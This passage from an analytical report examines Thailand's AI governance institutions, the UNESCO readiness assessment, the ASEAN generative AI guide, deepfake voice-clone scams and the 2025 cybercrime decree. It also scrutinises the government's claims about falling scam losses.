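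The assessors examine five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In Thailand they gathered evidence through consultations, surveys and interviews with more than 30 institutions. Organizations outside Prasert's ministry were mainly responsible for the assessment. NSTDA and NECTEC, both under the science ministry, led the work, the Thailand Development Research Institute helped write the recommendations, and the European Union paid for it. ETDA ran a companion project to turn UNESCO's principles into a national action plan, with a dashboard for monitoring progress.

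UNESCO found Thailand strongest in its digital foundations. More than 89 per cent of Thais use the internet, fixed broadband is among the fastest in the world, and government agencies have a system for exchanging data. Thailand ranked seventh in the 2024 Global Cybersecurity Index. In 2022, 29 per cent of its graduates had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, a higher share than in Britain or Australia.

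The legal gaps were more serious. The data protection act gives people no explicit right to refuse a decision made by a machine. Public bodies do not have to tell citizens when AI plays a part in a decision, or to screen the systems they buy for ethical and human rights problems. AIGC's guideline for executives already advised organisations to tell users about AI, but compliance was voluntary. UNESCO also found no established framework for testing, auditing or certifying AI systems, so buyers have little to rely on besides the supplier's claims.

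Thailand is also short of an estimated 80,000 AI professionals and spends only 1.21 per cent of its GDP on research and development. Only 0.5 per cent of civil servants are technical staff. Most government AI tools are in Central Thai, which disadvantages speakers of minority languages, and their design often excludes people with disabilities or limited literacy. In one survey cited by UNESCO, 87.8 per cent of people had heard of the data protection act but only 3.72 per cent understood it well.

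UNESCO recommended a method for assessing high-risk AI, ethical rules for government purchasing, dedicated testing facilities and AI lessons from kindergarten onwards. Some of this was already under way. Sak had said that ETDA was writing guidance on buying AI, and the 2025 draft principles proposed a right to contest automated decisions.

### AIGPC after the launch

ETDA presented AIGPC at the forum as a regional hub for training, certification and research, but the centre was still being set up a year after its June 2025 launch. Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026) reported that AIGC was "set to become" AIGPC and that ETDA was restructuring the centre for its regional role.

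ETDA also wants AIGPC to become a UNESCO Category 2 centre, an institute that works under UNESCO's auspices but remains legally separate from it. The application involves feasibility studies and reviews that will continue until early 2028. The partnership agreed in 2025 did not give AIGPC this status.

In November 2026 Post Today listed AIGPC's four main tasks as writing guidelines and tools, monitoring risks and laws, training people, and advising organisations. AIGC already did most of this. AIGPC adds the regional role and puts more emphasis on practice. Its main new tool is a Thai playbook based on UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. An organisation using the playbook defines the purpose of an AI system, identifies the people it could affect, assesses the risks, and puts safeguards in place before launch. The organisation also names someone responsible and monitors the results.

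ETDA promoted the playbook at AI Governance Week, from 29 June to 3 July 2026. More than 1,000 people attended and over 24,000 watched online, according to a press release on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The programme included red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. This begins to address the lack of testing that UNESCO had criticised, though a competition or workshop is not a certification system. ETDA also hoped to reach 3,000 executives by 2027 through an initial group of 40 trainers.

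At the same event, Chaichana announced the plan to introduce mandatory rules in state agencies within months. The rules would be Thailand's first real test of whether AIGC's advice works when agencies have to follow it. On 18 November, Post Today still described ETDA's framework as guidance for organisations.

AIGPC's work in schools began after a student used generative AI to manipulate a classmate's picture and circulated the result. GovInsider reported that ETDA had since trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics, simplified its generative AI guideline for them, and developed a school version of the playbook with teachers, parents and students.

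In July 2026 ETDA held a meeting on a governance framework for AI in education, with more than 100 participants, including teachers, parents and companies. Its partners were UNICEF, Silpakorn University and two agencies linked to the education ministry, the Office of the Basic Education Commission and the Institute for the Promotion of Teaching Science and Technology. The framework is meant to cover how schools choose and use AI, with rules on privacy, fairness and the protection of children. Prasert had been education minister for three months, but the Bangkokbiznews (2026) report on the meeting quotes Chaichana and does not mention him. Prasert's former ministry led the initiative, and there is no good reason to credit him with it.

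### ASEAN's advice to its members

Thailand hosted ASEAN's digital ministers in Bangkok on 16 and 17 January 2025, five months before the UNESCO forum. Prime Minister Paetongtarn chaired the meeting, according to Bangkok Post, and called for a regional mechanism to verify information online and ensure responsible use of AI. Prasert spoke mostly about cooperation against online scams. Shortly before the meeting, a caller using a cloned voice had tried to deceive Paetongtarn.

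A guide to generative AI was also launched at the meeting, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. It supplements a 2024 ASEAN guide that dealt mainly with older kinds of AI, and addresses six risks identified there. ASEAN (2025) recommends policies on matters such as security, AI safety research, and content provenance (ways to trace where a text or image came from). The new guide is mainly for governments deciding on policy, whereas AIGC's 2024 guideline explains how an organisation can manage its own AI.

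It is unclear how much of the guide came from Thailand. Thailand hosted the launch, and its entry in the OECD database describes the country as a key contributor to ASEAN's work on AI ethics but does not specify its contributions.

The guide's recommendations do not bind Thailand or any other ASEAN member, and ASEAN has no legislature that could turn them into law. Its members decide by consensus and generally avoid interfering in one another's affairs, so a binding AI regime would need an agreement that each government was willing to sign and carry out. Because the guide is voluntary, countries with very different laws and resources can accept it more easily. However, a Thai company faces no ASEAN penalty for disregarding it, and any enforceable duty must come from Thailand's own law.

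## Deepfakes, AI-enabled scams and the 2025 cybercrime decree

In January 2025 Prime Minister Paetongtarn said that a con artist using a cloned voice had nearly persuaded her to donate money. Posing as the leader of another ASEAN country, he sent her a voice clip over a chat app saying he wanted to work with her. She replied by text, and after missing his 11pm call she apologised the next morning and suggested a time to talk. According to The Nation's *Even I was almost fooled, says Paetongtarn on AI scam encounter* (2025), he then sent a second clip asking for money and claiming that Thailand was the only ASEAN country yet to contribute.

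Paetongtarn had heard the real leader speak and thought the scammer's imitation was perfect. "I almost believed it myself," she said, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Police to Probe After AI Scammers Target PM Paetongtarn* (2025). She became suspicious because the scammer asked for money and gave a bank account outside the leader's own country.

Paetongtarn told Prasert to investigate, partly because the gang had used a foreign app rather than Line, Thailand's usual messaging service. The national police chief ordered his own inquiry. Trairong Phiewphan, head of the police cybercrime bureau, said there was credible information that the gang had worked from a neighbouring country, the Bangkok Post reported. He thought the gang could have found Paetongtarn's details online, while she suspected it had got them from someone close to her whom it had already deceived.

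Prasert's public response dealt more with scams than AI. He called online scams an important problem because of the damage they did, and said the government's anti-scam centre needed a stronger structure, with Paetongtarn as its chair. He mentioned deepfakes and automated scams at the UNESCO forum that June. A limited search found no remarks by him on specific AI dangers beyond fraud, disinformation and deepfakes.

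### The hotline, DE-fence and the border cut-off

The Anti Online Scam Operation Centre (AOC) opened in November 2023, two months after Prasert took office. According to *Countering Digital Deception* (Pytlak, Eyler and Weatherby, 2025), victims call its 1441 hotline, and the centre works with financial agencies to trace and freeze the money. An emergency decree (a law that the cabinet issues with the force of an act and then submits to parliament for approval) had been in force since earlier that year. It provided for seven-day suspensions of suspicious transactions and made it a crime to supply "mule accounts", which criminals use to receive and move stolen money under someone else's name.

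In November 2024 the ministry announced DE-fence, a platform meant to warn people before they pay scammers, whereas the hotline helps those who already have. It uses live data from telecom companies and their regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), to sort calls and texts into three lists. Numbers confirmed as fraudulent go on a blacklist, suspicious ones such as internet-based calls on a grey list, and those of government agencies and registered institutions on a whitelist. The Nation's *Digital Economy Ministry targets online scams* (2024) reported that the platform was expected to be running in early 2025. In late April 2025 Prasert presided as 16 public and private bodies signed an agreement to help develop and publicise it, according to the Department of Special Investigation (DSI, 2025).

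DE-fence would probably not have protected Paetongtarn, because her caller used a chat app and the system's first phase covered phone calls and text messages, with social media to follow. It also checks the caller's number rather than the voice.

On 5 February 2025 the Thai government cut electricity, fuel and internet supplies to towns in Myanmar that it believed were sheltering scam gangs. Many of these gangs work from guarded compounds near the border, some staffed by trafficked workers. Officials also disconnected ten suspicious internet cables that nobody had claimed. Prasert admitted that the restrictions had disrupted service for some Thai users. Pytlak and colleagues found that at least one scam operation kept running, and by June the authorities were considering wider cuts.

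### What the decree requires

On 8 April 2025 Prasert announced that the cabinet had approved a second emergency decree amending the first. He said it would help victims recover their money faster, according to The Nation's *Cabinet approves two draft decrees to speed up refunds* (2025). The decree took effect on 13 April. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Regulation on Technology Crimes* defines technology crime to include using a computer system to commit fraud, extortion or blackmail, so the term covers voice-cloning scams as well as scams that don't use AI.

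Banks, payment companies and digital-asset businesses must share information about suspicious accounts and suspend those linked to crime. Telecom companies must filter text messages to the NBTC's standards and cut off numbers on its orders. Social media platforms must also follow anti-fraud standards, and draft rules for them went out for comment in May 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Seeks Comments On Draft Safe Harbor Rules For Social Media Platforms* (2025).

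All these companies may have to share a victim's loss unless they prove that they met their regulator's standards. If a bank skipped a check that the central bank required, it could owe compensation. If the bank, the phone company and the platform all followed their rules, the victim bears the whole loss. The January draft had based liability on negligence, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Prepares to Enhance Legal Measures against Cybercrime* (2025). The final decree is clearer for companies because they can point to a written standard, but a victim's protection now depends on how strict that standard is. The 2026 draft AI act, by contrast, does not give companies a defence for meeting such standards.

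The decree also turned the AOC into the Center for the Prevention and Suppression of Technology Crimes, a joint task force inside the ministry that includes the police, the central bank and the Anti-Money Laundering Office. The press still often calls it the AOC. The centre can immediately suspend transactions when it has credible evidence of a crime, and demand account information from banks. It can also list people and digital wallets that financial companies must refuse to serve, and pass suspect phone numbers to the NBTC. It must report every month, according to LawPlus' *Financial Institutions and Business Operators Are Liable to Damages* (2025). A company that disobeys the centre's orders on accounts faces a fine of up to 500,000 baht, and a responsible director faces up to a year in prison.

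The decree also punishes trading in personal data for criminal use with up to five years in prison. Gangs need names and numbers to choose their targets. A committee under the anti-money-laundering law can now return frozen money without waiting for a court case, but the detailed refund procedure did not take effect until 12 August 2026, sixteen months after the decree. Victims have 90 days to file a claim once the government has published details of the crime.

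### Objections to the decree

Before the decree took effect, companies complained that it set no clear threshold for liability and left them open to exploitation, according to *Platforms, banks in Thailand to share cybercrime liability under new decree* (Tun-atiruj, 2025). Mantharee Utchin, a vice-president of the Supreme Court, was more concerned about innocent account holders. In a study for the Constitutional Court's college, she argued that officials and banks had gained wide discretion to disclose data and freeze money without enough guidance or supervision by the courts. She proposed an independent panel to review such orders and an appeals system. Her concern has some force, because the authorities suspended 181,989 accounts in the decree's first 14 weeks.

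The Thailand Consumers Council thought the decree too weak. Its secretary-general, Saree Ongsomwang, said in January 2026 that fraud had become more complex and that victims still often had to sue to get their money back, according to The Nation's *New cyber decree ‘not enough’ as fake apps spread* (2026). The article distinguishes phishing and spoofing, which the decree covers, from cases in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves. A donation prompted by a cloned voice could easily be one of these cases. The council wanted transfers delayed to give people time to check before the money left their accounts. A delay would help especially against deepfakes, since it would work even if nobody recognised the voice as fake.

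Saree also said that the NBTC's rules had slowed some companies, which could previously shut off a fraudulent SIM card as soon as they detected it but now had to wait for an order.

### The ministry's own use of AI

The ministry used AI to find suspicious websites and platforms. Prasert said in July 2025 that the system did the work of 94 officials and cut the time needed to file court complaints by five days, according to The Nation's *Prasert: New decree prevented damages* (2025). He expected it to increase suspensions of scam web addresses by 70.7 per cent by the end of the year. These figures measure speed and volume, not accuracy. The system may also flag lawful sites, and gangs can replace blocked pages with new ones.

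### Did losses halve?

Prasert's best-known claim was that the government's crackdown had halved losses from call scams. In the Bangkok Post's *Call-scam losses halved to B50m a day, digital minister says*, he put the losses at about 100 million baht a day at first, 60 to 70 million after the hotline opened, and less than 50 million after the border cut-off. All these figures depend on what victims reported.

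The claim about the hotline does not fit other official data. Victims of technology crime reported losses of more than 37 billion baht between October 2023 and September 2024, or about 100 million a day, and the hotline was open for most of that time. Police put the average at 117 million baht a day in early 2024, according to Bangkok Post's *Digital Ministry's cyber blitz saves B3bn*.

The figure of less than 50 million is more plausible. Police counted losses of 65 million baht a day from all online crime in February 2025, so losses from calls alone could well have been below 50 million. But the original 100 million looks like a total for all online crime. If it was, the two figures are not comparable, and part of the apparent fall came from counting fewer kinds of fraud.

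Losses still fell, with police recording 11.3 billion baht from October 2024 to February 2025, 3.3 billion less than a year earlier. But four of those five months were over before the border cut-off, so the cut-off cannot explain most of the decline. By mid-2024 the NBTC had suspended more than 3 million SIM cards, and that August the banks began sharing information through a central fraud register. Early 2024 was also an unusually bad period to compare with. Reporting may have changed too, since many victims stay silent out of shame or do not know where to complain.

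Prasert also said reported cybercrime had fallen by at least 20 per cent since the cut-off, from 31,159 cases in January to 25,487 since 5 February, according to Bangkok Post's *Scam losses fall by B200m*. Those figures give a fall of 18 per cent, and the comparison means little without adjusting for the length of each period. He said complaints about call scams had fallen much more, by 67 per cent, as one would expect if the cut-off had disrupted call centres but had little effect on other fraud.

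Annual figures show a smaller improvement. Thairath's *Scammer Threats Persist* (2026) cites data from SCB EIC, the research arm of Siam Commercial Bank, that put losses from technology crime at 29 billion baht in 2023, 39 billion in 2024 and 32 billion in 2025. Losses in 2025 were 18 per cent lower than in 2024 but still higher than in 2023, the year Prasert took office. Thairath's *Updated Scam Tactics* (2025) reports a lower total from the anti-scam centre, 24.9 billion baht for 2025 up to 24 December.

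### The 5.8 billion baht "prevented"

In July 2025 Prasert said that the new decree had prevented about 5.8 billion baht in losses. The precise figure was 5.895 billion, for 88,995 cases the centre handled between 14 April and 20 July. He did not explain how the ministry had calculated what victims would otherwise have lost.

The ministry may have counted the full value of the complaints it received as "prevented" losses, including money that the scammers kept. The centre handled about 908 cases a day in those 14 weeks, almost the same as its average for the whole of 2025. The "prevented" losses come to 60 million baht a day, close to what victims were reporting as lost. A better measure would be the amount frozen before scammers could move it and returned to victims. Until the ministry publishes its method, the 5.8 billion baht figure is not good evidence that the decree worked.

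### How much of this is AI?

None of these totals separates AI-enabled fraud from the rest, and most Thai scams do not need AI. Online shopping fraud, such as taking payment for goods that never arrive, accounts for 73 per cent of cases, according to SCB EIC. Impersonation, where a cloned voice is most obviously useful, accounts for 7 per cent. The share involving AI could be higher than that, because AI can help criminals write messages or make fake advertisements, but it would be wrong to treat 32 billion baht as the cost of AI fraud.

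The available figures on deepfakes are regional or global. Pytlak and colleagues cite a UN finding that the amount of deepfake content linked to fraud in Southeast Asia rose by 600 per cent in early 2024, but this does not show how much money was stolen with it. According to Thairath, Thailand's data protection regulator in 2026 cited a global rise of 180 per cent in AI and deepfake fraud over a year.

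### Scams under Chaichanok

Chaichanok has spoken more directly than Prasert about AI as a tool for fraud. In The Nation's *Working-age people targeted by AI deepfake scams, warns AOC 1441* (2026), he warned that criminals were using it to make highly credible content. The AOC 1441 centre expected four kinds of scam to remain common in 2026: links sent by text or Line, deepfaked faces and voices, fake QR codes in public places, and investment schemes promising unrealistic returns. A deepfake caller might pose as a relative who needs money or an official threatening a court case. The centre advises people to check through an official channel before paying. The labelling duties in the 2026 draft AI act are unlikely to help much against these scams, because scammers have no reason to comply.

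Call-centre scams still cause large losses per case. The Nation's *DE Ministry warns of four scam trends to watch in 2026* (2025) gives 32,000 cases and losses of 2.66 billion baht, or about 83,000 baht per case. Scams on Facebook were four times as common but cost victims about 22,000 baht per case. The call-screening app Whoscall counted 173 million scam calls and texts to Thais in 2025, 3 per cent more than in 2024, according to Thai Newsroom's *Thais hit by scam calls and SMS 173 million times in 2025* (2026).

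Reported losses changed little in early 2026 and then fell sharply. Thairath's *Government Reports 121,921 Online Crime Cases in First Four Months of 2026* (2026) puts them at 7.48 billion baht from January to April, or about 62 million a day. In late May the ministry put the daily figure at 25 million baht, and the total for June was 530 million, less than 18 million a day. SCB EIC's figure of 9.3 billion for January to July is consistent with this fall. Officials credited closer data sharing between agencies, banks and telecom companies. The number of cases fell much less than the losses, so losses seem to have fallen mainly because each victim lost less.

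Chaichanok said in August that fraud had fallen by more than 50 per cent in eight months. By November the ministry was claiming that losses had fallen by over 42 per cent (Jaruphan, 2026, *ช็อกคนไทย! สแกมเมอร์สูบเงินพุ่ง 6.5 หมื่นล้าน*).

Surveys also show a fall in losses, though from a much higher level. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud group, put Thais' estimated annual losses at 110 billion baht in its 2025 study and 65.86 billion in its 2026 study. Its estimates include unreported losses but extrapolate from small samples. The 2026 survey covered 1,290 adults, 79 per cent of whom had come across a scam in the past year, up from 72 per cent in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026).
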